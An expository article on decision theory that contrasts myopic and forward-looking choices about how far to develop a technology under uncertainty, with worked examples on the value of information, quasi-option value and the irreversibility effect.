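# Myopic and forward-looking development decisions: the value of what is learned by pushing a technology further

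## What does it mean to be myopic about how far to push a technology?

A developer has to decide how far to take a new technology before anyone knows whether it will do more good than harm. Decision theorists and economists distinguish two ways of making that choice. A myopic developer picks the level of development that looks best given its current beliefs. A forward-looking developer also considers what it would learn from the next step and how that would change its later choices. This is part of a wider body of work on learning through action, in which a choice brings both a payoff and information about which choices are good. The distinction applies to medicines and financial products as much as to artificial intelligence.

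### The basic model

A small model is enough to state the difference exactly. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a technology by a single number, its level l, which starts at zero and rises with development up to some large maximum. For AI, the level might be the size of the largest models, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. For biotechnology, it might be how far synthetic biology research has advanced, and for finance, how many customers have adopted a new product.

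The technology is either beneficial (state θ = 1) or harmful (θ = 0), and the developer does not know which. Two states are a crude simplification, since most technologies do some good and some harm, but they allow the developer's view of the state to be fully described by one number, its belief μ, which is the probability it currently assigns to the technology being beneficial.

Each combination of state and level has a payoff u(θ, l). Typically the payoff rises with the level if the technology is beneficial and falls with the level if it is harmful. The developer does not know the state, so it has to weigh the two cases by its belief:

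U(μ, l) = μ · u(1, l) + (1 − μ) · u(0, l)

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this expected payoff has a single peak for any given belief, and that the peak occurs at a higher level when the developer is more optimistic.

The last condition is irreversibility, meaning that the level can rise or stay where it is but cannot fall. The paper's example is that people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how. The condition suits knowledge better than products. A company can withdraw a product from sale, so the model's financial example concerns "sticky" products, which are hard to take back once customers have them. Where withdrawal is easy and complete, much of the argument that follows is weaker.

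### The one-shot optimum

If the developer will never learn anything more, its best choice is the level with the highest expected payoff given its current belief. This level is called the one-shot optimum.

Koh and Sanguanmoo work through the case of a developer that dislikes risk. A technology at level l is worth l in money if it is beneficial and −l if it is harmful. The developer's payoff is −exp(−γl) in the good state and −exp(γl) in the bad one, where the positive number γ measures how strongly it dislikes risk. These payoffs are all negative, but only comparisons between them matter. At level zero the payoff is −1 in either state. As the level increases, the good-state payoff rises towards 0 but never reaches it, while the bad-state payoff falls faster and faster without limit.

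The expected payoff is therefore

U(μ, l) = −μ exp(−γl) − (1 − μ) exp(γl)

A slightly higher level brings a gain of γμ exp(−γl) through the good state and a loss of γ(1 − μ) exp(γl) through the bad state. At low levels the gain is the larger of the two, provided the developer thinks the technology more likely beneficial than harmful. As the level rises the gain shrinks and the loss grows, and the best level is where they are equal. Setting them equal gives exp(2γl) = μ/(1 − μ), and taking natural logarithms gives

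l = log(μ/(1 − μ)) / (2γ)

The ratio μ/(1 − μ) is the odds that the technology is beneficial. If the belief is below one half, the formula gives a negative number, but levels cannot be negative, so the one-shot optimum is zero.

When γ = 1, a developer with a belief of 0.9 sees odds of nine to one, and its one-shot optimum is half the logarithm of 9, or 1.10. Its expected payoff there is −0.60, against −1 for never starting. The payoff would fall to −0.86 at level 2 and to −2.05 at level 3, which is much worse than never starting. A developer with a belief of 0.5 should stay at level 0, and even one with a belief of 0.99 should go only to 2.30. Greater risk aversion (a higher γ) lowers these levels. With γ = 2, the developer with a belief of 0.9 stops at 0.55.

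Irreversibility matters when beliefs can fall. Suppose the developer with γ = 1 has pushed the technology to 1.10 based on a belief of 0.9, and bad news then lowers its belief to 0.7. The one-shot optimum is now 0.42, but the developer cannot undo the development and has to stay at 1.10. Its expected payoff there is −1.13, compared with −0.92 at 0.42.

A myopic developer goes to the one-shot optimum if that lies above its present level, and otherwise stays put. A forward-looking developer chooses a plan, which is a rule that sets in advance whether to stop or continue for every level and every belief it might come to hold. One available plan is to imitate the myopic developer, so the forward-looking developer can expect to do at least as well, judged by its own beliefs and payoffs. This is true only on average, and it can still be unlucky. Other people are not necessarily better off, if some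 of the harm falls on them.

### Why news has no expected direction

A developer that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect the next result to make it more optimistic on average, so this cannot be its reason to go on. To give the intuition, Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, asks anyone who expects to change their mind, "why haven't you done so already?" The developer's belief today equals the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it might hold tomorrow, a property that mathematicians call being a martingale.

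In one of Liang's examples, a drug is either good or bad. A good drug cures a patient with probability 3/4, and a bad one with probability 1/4. Suppose the developer starts with a belief of 0.9 that the drug is good and treats one patient. The chance of a cure is 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.70. By Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence), the belief rises to 0.964 after a cure and falls to 0.75 after a failure, which has a chance of 0.30. The average of the two, 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.75, is again 0.9. A confident developer should therefore expect a small rise in belief most of the time and a larger fall less often, and the two cancel on average.

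This describes what the developer can predict from what it currently knows. Someone who already knew the drug was good would expect the developer's confidence to grow, because, as *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) notes, the expected belief in a true hypothesis increases with more data. In the example, the developer's average belief after one patient is 0.911 if the drug is good and 0.804 if it is bad. The developer does not know which is true, so it weights these two averages nine to one, which gives its current belief of 0.9.

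Real decision makers may lack this property. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a test for it that compares each change in an agent's belief with the belief it held just before. If the agent is rational, the earlier belief should not help predict the change. If high beliefs tend to rise further, the agent is entrenching itself, and if they tend to fall back, it has been over-reacting.

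The martingale property implies that information has no value to a developer that cannot change its level in response. Suppose the developer with γ = 1 has the drug as its technology and is committed to level 1.10 whatever the trial shows. Its expected payoff is −0.43 after a cure and −1.00 after a failure. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, these average −0.60, the same as its expected payoff before the trial. This holds for any fixed level, because U is linear in μ when l is fixed.

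Information has value only if the developer can change its choice in response. A cure raises the one-shot optimum from 1.10 to 1.65, and a failure lowers it to 0.55. A developer that has not yet committed can choose the level that fits the result, and the expected gain from being able to do so is the information value of the trial. A developer already at 1.10 can respond to a cure but not to a failure, because it cannot go back down.

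### Three things called myopia

The word "myopic" has several meanings in the literature, and they are easy to run together.

One way to be myopic is not to care about the future. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) uses the standard formula, in which the value of an action is today's payoff plus δ times the expected value of everything that comes after. The discount factor δ is the weight given to the future. A developer with δ = 0 would ignore a harm due next year even if it were certain to happen.

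A developer can also be myopic by caring about the future but not expecting to learn. It may give next year full weight, but it plans as though its current belief were final. This is the main sense of "myopic" here, and the one-shot optimum is myopic in this sense. Such a developer doesn't worry about irreversibility when it plans, because it never expects to change its mind and want to go back.

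A myopic developer still updates its belief by Bayes' rule when news arrives, and then finds its new one-shot optimum. But it does not expect to learn, so it never takes a step, or holds one back, for the sake of the news. *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (2026) sets up a benchmark of this type, with a manufacturer and a retailer who are unsure how much customers want. Both firms use each period's sales to update their beliefs, but neither considers how today's price or order will affect what they know tomorrow.

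In that pricing model no stock carries over, and only beliefs link one period to the next. Ignoring the future and ignoring future learning therefore lead to the same choices, which is probably one reason writers often call both "myopic". Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, likewise study a decision maker who updates correctly and maximises each period's payoff, such as an advertiser setting a budget. They consider this natural for automated systems, including AI agents that handle a recurring decision, because such systems maximise the per-period objective in their code.

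For technology, the two meanings can imply different decisions. Suppose a project costs money this year and earns it back over the following ten. A developer that does not care about the future will not build it, but one that cares and expects to learn nothing may well build it, and may build it to the right level if its present belief happens to be correct.

The remaining meaning of myopia is looking only one step ahead. This is common in Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which experiment to run next when experiments are expensive. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls a rule myopic if it considers only the immediate effect of the next experiment. Such rules are used because planning further means predicting future observations and the decisions that would follow from them, which is often too hard to compute even for two steps.

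The knowledge gradient is a rule for bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, as a gambler chooses among slot machines. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) explains that the rule treats the current decision as the last opportunity to learn. It takes into account how one more observation would affect later choices, and assumes that whichever option then looks best will be chosen from then on. A developer following the rule still expects to learn from the current step, and would sometimes take it partly for the information, which a developer at the one-shot optimum never does. In the terms used here, the rule is slightly forward-looking.

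### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A forward-looking developer needs to know where its information will come from. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two sources. Learning by doing happens only when the technology's level rises. A lender with a new kind of loan learns how often borrowers default by lending to more of them, and it learns nothing further this way if it keeps the scheme at its present size. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, whatever the level. If a medicine has a side effect that takes five years to appear, doctors will see it after five years even if they don't treat more patients.

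Learning by doing risks pushing a technology irreversibly further before it turns out to be dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the gains from a technology that turns out to be good. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025) describes a case similar to learning by doing outside technology policy, in which an investor cannot take back money already put into a project but knows that every further investment will immediately reveal more about what the project is worth.

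The two sources need not be independent. Results at a high level can change how a developer interprets earlier results from a lower one. Some facts can be found only with both a high level and enough time. For example, a long trial at small doses would miss a slow side effect that occurs only at large doses, and so would a short trial at large doses.

Because a developer can learn both from pushing a technology further and from the passage of time, there is also more than one way to be short-sighted. A developer who chooses the one-shot optimum ignores both sources. In *Technology Speed Limits*, however, Koh and Sanguanmoo use "myopically optimal" for a choice that accounts for learning by doing and ignores only what the passage of time might reveal.

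## What is the information from one more step worth?

A developer that learns only by doing learns nothing by waiting, so at each level it can either stop for good or take the next step and decide again. If information also came with time, waiting would be a third option. The value of the next step depends on the decisions that would follow it, so the calculation has to start with the last decision and work backward.

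### Working backwards

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the developer collects its payoff once, at the level where it stops, and its problem is to choose a rule for when to stop. Suppose for simplicity that levels come in whole steps up to a last level L. A developer at L has nothing left to decide, so the value of being there with belief μ is just the expected payoff:

V(L, μ) = U(μ, L)

At any lower level the value is the larger of two numbers:

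V(l, μ) = max{ U(μ, l), E[V(l + 1, μ′)] }

Here U(μ, l) is the payoff from stopping now, and E[V(l + 1, μ′)] is the expected value after the next step, where μ′ is the developer's belief after seeing what level l + 1 reveals. The expectation averages over what the developer might learn there. The value at L determines the value at L − 1, and so on down to the developer's current level.

A myopic developer solves the same problem with μ in place of μ′, and the recursion then reduces to finding the one-shot optimum.

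### A technology with three levels

Take a technology with levels 0, 1 and 2, where level 1 might be a pilot and level 2 a full release.

| Level | Payoff if beneficial | Payoff if harmful | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 5μ − 3 |
| 2 | 10 | −12 | 22μ − 12 |

At a belief of 0.5 the expected payoffs are 0, −0.5 and −1, so a myopic developer stays at level 0.

Now suppose that reaching level 1 reveals the state with certainty. A developer that finds the technology beneficial goes on to level 2 and gets 10. One that finds it harmful stays at level 1, because it cannot go back and level 2 would be worse, and gets −3. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the step is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5, even though levels 1 and 2 each look like a losing choice at this belief.

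At other beliefs μ, the step is worth 10μ − 3(1 − μ), or 13μ − 3. The forward-looking developer goes ahead when this is positive, which is when μ exceeds 3/13, or about 0.231. The myopic developer goes ahead only when μ exceeds 12/22, or about 0.545, because only then is the expected payoff at level 2 positive. It never aims for level 1, which has a positive expected payoff only when μ is above 0.6, where level 2 is better. When μ is between 0.231 and 0.545, only the forward-looking developer starts.

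(These payoffs break Koh and Sanguanmoo's single-peak assumption for beliefs between 0.529 and 0.6, where the expected payoff falls from level 0 to level 1 and then rises again. A developer that compared its present level only with the next one would not move until 0.6.)

Near the lower cutoff, the forward-looking developer takes a step that will probably turn out badly. At a belief of 0.25, it has a 75% chance of ending up stuck at level 1 with a harmful technology. It takes the step because the other outcome is worth 10, which leaves an expected gain of 0.25.

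Irreversibility accounts for part of what the developer gives up here. If it could return from level 1 to level 0 at no cost, a bad result would leave it with 0 instead of −3. The step would then be worth 5 at a belief of 0.5, and worth trying at any belief above zero.

### Why free information cannot hurt

The information value of a step can now be written as a formula:

information value = E[max U(μ′, l)] − max U(μ, l)

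Both maxima are over the levels still open to the developer. In the example, with a belief of 0.5 and the developer at level 1, the expected payoff from choosing after the news is 3.5. Without the news, the best choice is to stay at level 1, with an expected payoff of −0.5, so the information is worth 4. The step lowers the expected payoff by 0.5, and adding the information value of 4 gives the 3.5.

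The value of the information depends on μ, the probability the developer assigns to the technology being beneficial. When μ is below 9/17 (about 0.529), a developer at level 1 would stay there without news. If the technology is beneficial, the news lets the developer move up and gain 8, so the information is worth 8μ. When μ is above 9/17, the developer would go on to level 2 without news. If the technology is harmful, the news lets the developer stop and avoid a loss of 9, so the information is worth 9(1 − μ). The value is highest, at 4.24, when μ is 9/17, where a developer without news is indifferent between stopping at level 1 and going on.

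The value of information cannot be negative if the information is free and the developer may ignore it. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) argue that someone who maximises expected utility can ignore any information that does not improve the decision. Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee (1991), in *Strategic information manipulation in duopolies*, give a geometric argument for a single decision maker. For any fixed level, the expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the belief. A developer that picks the best level is always on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards. News may move the belief in either direction, but on average it leaves the belief at its present value. Because the upper edge never bends downwards, the average payoff across the possible new beliefs is at least the payoff at the present belief.

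In the example, the lines for levels 1 and 2 cross at 0.529. The information has a positive value if good and bad news would leave the belief on opposite sides of that point. Otherwise the developer makes the same choice either way, and the information is worth nothing.

The general theory of which information is better goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Blackwell used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, someone who sees A's result can do at least as well as someone who sees B's. He proved that this holds whenever a person with A's result could imitate B's by adding random noise. For two possible states of the world, he also proved the converse, so if adding noise to A's result cannot imitate B's, B is better for some decision.

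QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares a signal that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. From a belief of 0.5, the 80% signal moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and the 60% signal only to 0.6 or 0.4. Someone who has the 80% signal can reproduce the 60% signal by randomly reversing the result one time in three, but adding noise to the 60% signal cannot reproduce the 80% signal. Anyone can also reproduce a worthless signal by ignoring the one they have, which is another reason information never has negative value.

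The result applies to a single decision maker, whereas Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee give examples in which two competing firms adjust their output to make the market price less informative. It also applies to information that can be had without giving anything up, whereas a developer that learns by doing has to take a step it cannot undo.

### When the evidence may be wrong

Few pilots settle the matter. Suppose that the signal at level 1 is right with probability q, whichever state is true, and that the developer starts from a belief of 0.5. After a good result its belief is q, and after a bad one it is 1 − q. If it goes on after a good result and stops after a bad one, the step is worth

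0.5 × (22q − 12) + 0.5 × (5(1 − q) − 3) = 8.5q − 5

This is positive only when q exceeds 0.588. The signal starts to affect the developer's choices at 0.529, because from there on a good result is enough to make level 2 better than level 1. If q is 0.55, for instance, the information is worth 0.175, but the developer loses 0.5 by taking the step. A developer already at level 1 should use such a signal, but a developer at level 0 should not go to level 1 to get it. If q is below 0.529, the developer would still revise its belief on seeing the result but would make the same choice.

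The same calculation at other beliefs gives the lowest belief at which the step pays.

| Chance that the signal is right | Lowest belief at which the step pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.545 |
| 0.6 | 0.493 |
| 0.75 | 0.396 |
| 0.9 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.231 |

If the signal is uninformative, the forward-looking developer has the same cutoff as the myopic one. As the signal becomes more informative, the forward-looking cutoff falls while the myopic cutoff doesn't change.

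The developer needs a more reliable signal when the worst case is more severe. Suppose that a full release of a harmful technology yields −1,200 instead of −12. If the signal is perfect, the forward-looking cutoff is still 0.231, because the developer would never take a harmful technology to level 2. But if the signal is right 99% of the time, a developer who starts with a belief of 0.5 has a belief of 0.99 after a good result. Level 2 would then yield 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,200 = −2.1, compared with 1.95 at level 1. The developer would stop at level 1 whatever the result, so the signal has no value and the step is worth −0.5.

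The value of the step also depends on the form of the evidence. With the original payoffs, suppose that the pilot settles the question with probability p and otherwise shows nothing. At a belief of 0.5, the information is worth 4p, so the step is worth taking if p exceeds 1/8. When p is just above 1/8, someone who guessed whenever the pilot showed nothing would be right about 56% of the time, yet an ordinary signal of that accuracy would not justify the step.

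This also shows that Blackwell's comparison does not rank every pair of experiments. Someone who only wants to guess the state does slightly better with a signal that is right 58% of the time than with a pilot that is conclusive 15% of the time, since the pilot would make their guess right 57.5% of the time. The pilot is better for the developer, because the step is worth 0.1 with the pilot and −0.07 with the signal. The developer needs strong evidence to justify level 2, and only the pilot can provide it.

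*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that even the first small amount of information has a positive value in any non-trivial problem if, for each amount, the decision maker gets the signal best suited to the decision. With the worst-suited signal, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. A developer that can design its own pilot should therefore first work out which result would change its decision.

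### When myopia is too rash

The myopic developer has been too cautious so far, but it can also move too fast. Suppose it believes with probability 0.6 that the technology is beneficial, and it can jump from level 0 straight to level 2, for example by releasing a product to everyone without a pilot. The expected payoffs are 0 at level 1 and 1.2 at level 2, so it jumps. A forward-looking developer goes to level 1 first, learns the state, and continues only if the technology is beneficial. This plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−3) = 4.8. Even if the signal at level 1 is right only three times in four, the plan is still worth 2.7.

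| Belief | Myopic choice | Its expected payoff | Forward-looking choice | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | stay at 0 | 0 | stay at 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | stay at 0 | 0 | step to 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | stay at 0 | 0 | step to 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | jump to 2 | 1.2 | step to 1 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | jump to 2 | 7.8 | step to 1 | 8.7 |

The myopic developer makes both errors because it treats its present belief as final. If it is pessimistic, it sees no reason to start, and if it is optimistic, it sees no reason to stop on the way. The loss is largest, at about 4.1, when its belief is around 0.545. There it is indifferent between staying and jumping, and it loses about the same amount either way.

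If the developer has to pass through level 1 and decides again there, the rash error disappears. The myopic developer with a belief of 0.6 sets out for level 2, but at level 1 it learns the state. If the technology is harmful, the developer now wants to be at level 0, but it cannot go back, so it stays at level 1. It does the same as the forward-looking developer and has the same expected payoff of 4.8, although it never planned to learn anything.

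More generally, a forward-looking developer never stops before a myopic one if both pass through every level and get the same news there. Whenever the myopic developer wants to move up, it expects some higher level to be worth more than stopping. The forward-looking developer could go to that same level and ignore all news on the way, so continuing is worth at least as much to it. The myopic developer can therefore err only by stopping too soon or not starting. In *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions*, Salmi, Laiho and Murto (2019) model irreversible expansion and likewise see no reason to delay when everything an action can teach arrives at once.

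The protection works only if the developer learns the results before committing to the next level. A pilot that runs while the company is already shipping the full release gives no such protection. A myopic developer also won't do anything to preserve the chance to decide again. Suppose that stopping at level 1 to read the results lowers the developer's payoff by 0.9. The pause avoids a loss of 9 if the technology is harmful, so a forward-looking developer pauses unless its belief is above 0.9. A myopic developer expects to learn nothing from the pause, so it would not pause at any belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo's developer decides continually as the level rises, so their model excludes skipping levels by assumption. It is an open question whether the development of a real technology has to pass through levels where the developer learns enough, early enough.

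### Choosing a higher level in order to learn

The classic general result predates these models of technology. Grossman, Kihlstrom and Mirman (1977), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Production of Information and Learning By Doing*, studied people who learn from what they consume or produce, such as a consumer trying a new product with unknown properties. They concluded that such a person consumes or produces more than the myopic optimum, because doing so produces more information.

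Two periods are enough to see why. Let x be today's level, and let W(μ′) be the best payoff available tomorrow with belief μ′. The person chooses x to maximise

U(μ, x) + E[W(μ′)]

where the distribution of μ′ depends on x. Suppose that a higher x always gives a more informative result in Blackwell's sense. Any level below the myopic optimum then pays less today and teaches less for tomorrow, so it cannot be the best choice. Going slightly above the optimum costs almost nothing, since the payoff is flat at its peak, and it adds some information. Wherever that information has a value at the margin, the best level is strictly above the myopic one.

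A higher level often gives better information. Suppose a product's quality is either 1 or 2 per unit, and the consumer observes quality times quantity plus random noise. With 5 units the two possible averages are 5 apart, and with 20 units they are 20 apart. The noise is the same size in both cases, so the two qualities are easier to tell apart with 20 units. *Learning, Experimentation, and the Optimal Output Decisions of a Competitive Firm* reaches a similar conclusion for a firm that is unsure about demand. A firm that experiments tends to overproduce, by an amount that depends partly on how far ahead it plans.

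The result holds only if today's level affects what the person learns, and what they learn affects what they do later. Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee show that when both conditions are met, firms will depart from the myopic level. A single firm always moves in whichever direction gives more information, which may mean producing less.

Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano (1993), in *Monopoly Experimentation*, find conditions under which a monopolist produces more in order to learn about demand, and others under which it produces less. Suppose, for example, that when the firm sells Q units, the price will be either 12 − 2Q or 6 − Q/2, plus noise. If the firm has no costs and thinks the two demand curves are equally likely, its myopic output is 3.6, where the two possible prices are 0.6 apart. At an output of 3 they are 1.5 apart, so cutting output makes it easier to tell which demand curve is the true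 one.

Today's choice must also affect tomorrow only through beliefs. Datta, Mirman and Schlee (2002), in *Optimal Experimentation in Signal Dependent Decision Problems*, drop this condition and find that experimenting may then mean choosing less information. Pollution is a natural case, because today's emissions are still there tomorrow. Cunha-e-Sá and Santos (2007), in *Experimentation with Accumulation*, compare a regulator that considers how its choice affects learning with a "passive learner", which expects to learn but ignores that effect. Both regulators set consumption, which adds to a stock of pollution that gradually decays.

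If the two regulators don't know how fast the pollution decays, they choose the same consumption. Suppose the stock is 100 and either 80 or 90 will remain next year. More consumption raises both figures equally, so they stay 10 apart and the regulator learns nothing extra next year. It does learn more in later years, when there is a larger stock to decay, but the passive learner also foresees that. If the regulators don't know how much pollution each unit of consumption adds, higher consumption widens the gap between the two possible figures, and the regulators choose differently. Even then, Cunha-e-Sá and Santos reject as naive the view that one should always consume more to learn more, because beliefs interact with the stock of pollution.

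The remaining condition is that the person can go back. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) point out in *Gradual learning from incremental actions* that learning always raises the chosen level in Grossman, Kihlstrom and Mirman's model and others like it because actions in those models are reversible.

Suppose that the developer of the three-level technology chooses a level in each of two periods, can go down as well as up, and collects the payoffs in the table each time. Levels 1 and 2 both reveal the state. With a belief of 0.5, the myopic choice is level 0, but the forward-looking developer starts at level 1, which is worth −0.5 now plus 5 later, more than either of the other levels. With a belief of 0.6, both developers start at level 2, which is worth 1.2 now plus 6 later, compared with 0 plus 6 for level 1. In both cases, the forward-looking developer starts at least as high as the myopic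 one. If it cannot go back and collects its payoff only once, it starts at level 1 with a belief of 0.6, below the myopic choice. Level 2 would reveal the state just as well, but the developer could no longer act on what it learned.

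## When does looking ahead mean going further, and when does it mean waiting?

If a developer also learns by waiting and cannot later undo an advance, looking ahead may lead it to wait where a myopic developer would go further.

This example returns to the three-level technology, at a belief of 0.6. Level 1 pays 2 if the technology is beneficial and −3 if it is harmful, level 2 pays 10 or −12, and level 0 pays nothing. This time the pilot at level 1 reveals nothing, but the developer will learn next period whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, whatever its level. The developer still collects its payoff once, at the level where it stops, and a payoff next period is worth δ times the same payoff today.

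The myopic developer jumps to level 2 at once and expects 1.2. A developer that waits at level 0 will go to level 2 if the technology is beneficial and stay put otherwise, so waiting is worth

δ × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 6δ

This is more than 1.2 whenever δ exceeds 0.2, so the developer should wait unless it is extremely impatient. Moving up to level 1 in the meantime would only hurt, because a developer stuck there with a harmful technology gets −3 instead of 0.

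At other beliefs, jumping now beats waiting only if μ exceeds 12/(22 − 10δ). This threshold for leaving level 0 is 0.545 for a myopic developer (δ = 0), and foresight raises it to 0.923 when δ = 0.9. When only the pilot could reveal the state, foresight lowered the threshold to 0.231.

Now suppose the pilot reveals the state immediately, and the developer will learn it next period even without the pilot. At a belief of 0.6, the pilot is worth 4.8 and waiting is worth 6δ, so the developer waits if δ is above 0.8. If the pilot's results also took a period to come in, the developer would never run it, because waiting would provide the same information at the same time without the risk of getting stuck. When free information is coming anyway, learning by doing is worthwhile only if it provides information sooner or provides better information.

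### The irreversibility effect

In the 1970s, economists worked out the argument for waiting to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that can't be restored once it is built on and whose future value is uncertain. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a two-period version. An official decides what share of the land to develop now and what share to develop later. Land developed now brings a known benefit in the first period. In the second period, all developed land brings either a gain or a loss. Benefits are proportional to the share developed, so the best choice today is to develop everything or nothing.

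Suppose developing everything yields a benefit B in the first period, and developed land yields 10 in the second period with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, without discounting. Developing now is worth B + 1.2. If no information will arrive, preserving the land now and developing it later is worth 1.2, so the official should develop now whenever B is positive. If the official will learn which yield will occur before the second period, preserving is worth 6, so the official should develop now only if B exceeds 4.8.

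The prospect of information raises the value of preserving from 1.2 to 6. The difference, 4.8, is the quasi-option value. It equals the loss the official can now avoid (12) times the probability of that loss (0.4). Arrow and Fisher proposed quasi-option value as a correction for officials who ignore future information. Such an official would make the right choice if they subtracted 4.8 from the value of developing now, as though it were a tax.

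Henry (1974) reached the same conclusion for all-or-nothing projects. He claimed more generally that a person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today, which is known as the irreversibility effect. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports strong laboratory support for this claim. Subjects making portfolio and investment decisions kept more flexibility when they expected more information.

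The argument requires all three conditions listed in the OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. If the land could return to its wild state at no cost, for instance, developing it now would be worth B + 6 and preserving it would be worth 6, so the official would again consider only whether B is positive.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even though the quasi-option value can never be negative. With B = 6, developing now is worth 7.2 and preserving is worth 6, so the official should build even though the information is valuable and building is irreversible. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a similar rule that firms should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information. Freeman (1984) thought the quasi-option value could be negative,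 but Fisher and Hanemann reply that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which is −1.2 in this example.

The two quantities are still easy to confuse, because investment analysts use "option value" for something close to the net benefit. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the quasi-option value is the value of learning if one preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the standard one for investments, is the net value of preserving when one expects to learn. With B = 2, the quasi-option value is 4.8 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8.

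The effect is clearest when the alternatives are otherwise equal. In *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, Costello and Kolstad (2015) consider a mine with the same expected environmental cost as mining elsewhere. If the mine's true cost is uncertain but will become known over time, a planner acting for society delays the mine until better information arrives.

### Epstein's condition

Arrow and Fisher assumed that benefits are proportional to the amount of development, and Henry assumed an all-or-nothing choice. A developer that can choose any level of development and faces nonlinear payoffs may behave differently. Epstein (1980) found a condition that settles many such cases. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates and applies it.

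Let W(l, μ′) be the highest payoff the developer can expect next period if it chooses level l today and its belief next period is μ′. The slope of W with respect to l measures how going slightly further today changes that payoff. Better information spreads the developer's possible beliefs further apart around the same average. If the slope is a concave function of the belief (its graph bends downwards), this spreading lowers the average slope, so the developer chooses a lower level today or the same one. If the slope is convex (its graph bends upwards), spreading raises the average slope, so the developer chooses a higher level or the same one.

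The risk-averse developer with γ = 1 and a belief of 0.9 has a one-shot optimum of 1.10. Suppose it collects a payoff in each of two equally weighted periods, and between the two, someone else treats one patient with the drug and publishes the result. A cure, which has probability 0.70, would raise the developer's optimum to 1.65, and a failure would lower it to 0.55.

After a cure, the developer will move up to 1.65 whatever today's level is, so going slightly further today makes no difference to next period. After a failure, it will be stuck at today's level. If that level is 1.10, the slope of its payoff there is −0.5. Failure has probability 0.3, so the average slope is 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15, and the developer should stop short of 1.10. Its best level today is 0.93.

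The slope of W rises linearly with the belief until it reaches zero and then stays at zero, so it is concave in the belief. With smoothly curving payoffs like these, irreversibility makes the slope concave whenever today's level matters next period only because the developer cannot go below it, and the irreversibility effect then holds.

Whether a forward-looking developer goes further or waits depends on whether it will later be unable to raise its level or unable to lower it. If it could lower its level next period but not raise it, say because its licence to expand is about to lapse, a cure would leave its level too low, so it would go up to 1.27 today. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds the same pattern when a policymaker is unsure whether an investment can be changed later. Initial investment is lower when it might be impossible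 to reduce later, and higher when it might be impossible to increase.

Sometimes it is not obvious which choice keeps more options open. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm builds a factory before it knows the price of its product and hires workers once it does. The prospect of learning the price may make the factory larger or smaller, which Epstein took as a failure of the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues disagree. If workers can easily replace machines, a small factory lets the firm vary its output more, and if they cannot, a large one does. They show that in both cases the prospect of learning the price moves the firm towards the more flexible size. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a general condition for the effect, which holds if information is worth more to a decision maker who has kept more flexibility.

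Epstein's savings example is harder to reconcile with the irreversibility effect. A person spreads their wealth over three periods and learns, before the second, what return their later savings will earn. If they strongly prefer to consume similar amounts in each period, the prospect of this information leads them to save less in the first. The irreversibility effect predicts that they will save more, because saving leaves them more options later. They save less because the information will make them better off in the later periods, by letting them divide their consumption better, and they enjoy some of that gain early by consuming more in the first period.

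In simulations by Narain and colleagues that separated dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption, the effect failed only when the dislike of uneven consumption was strong. They consider this case unusual because investment appraisals normally just add up discounted benefits. The developers considered here add up their payoffs in the same way.

### Information that only development provides

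In the wild-land model, information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984) pointed out that sometimes only development reveals what its effects will be. Waiting for better information is then useless, because it will never arrive without development.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. They ask whether developing is the only way to get the information and, if so, how much development it takes. Freeman had assumed that any development, however little, reveals everything. With proportional benefits, the official should then develop either the whole area or the smallest amount possible. In the numerical example, developing a tiny plot is worth almost 6, because it costs next to nothing and reveals the state, whereas leaving the land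 untouched is worth 1.2. Developing everything now is still right only if B exceeds about 4.8. This reverses Arrow and Fisher's conclusion, but the practical difference is small, because the official clears one tiny plot and leaves the rest alone until the results are in.

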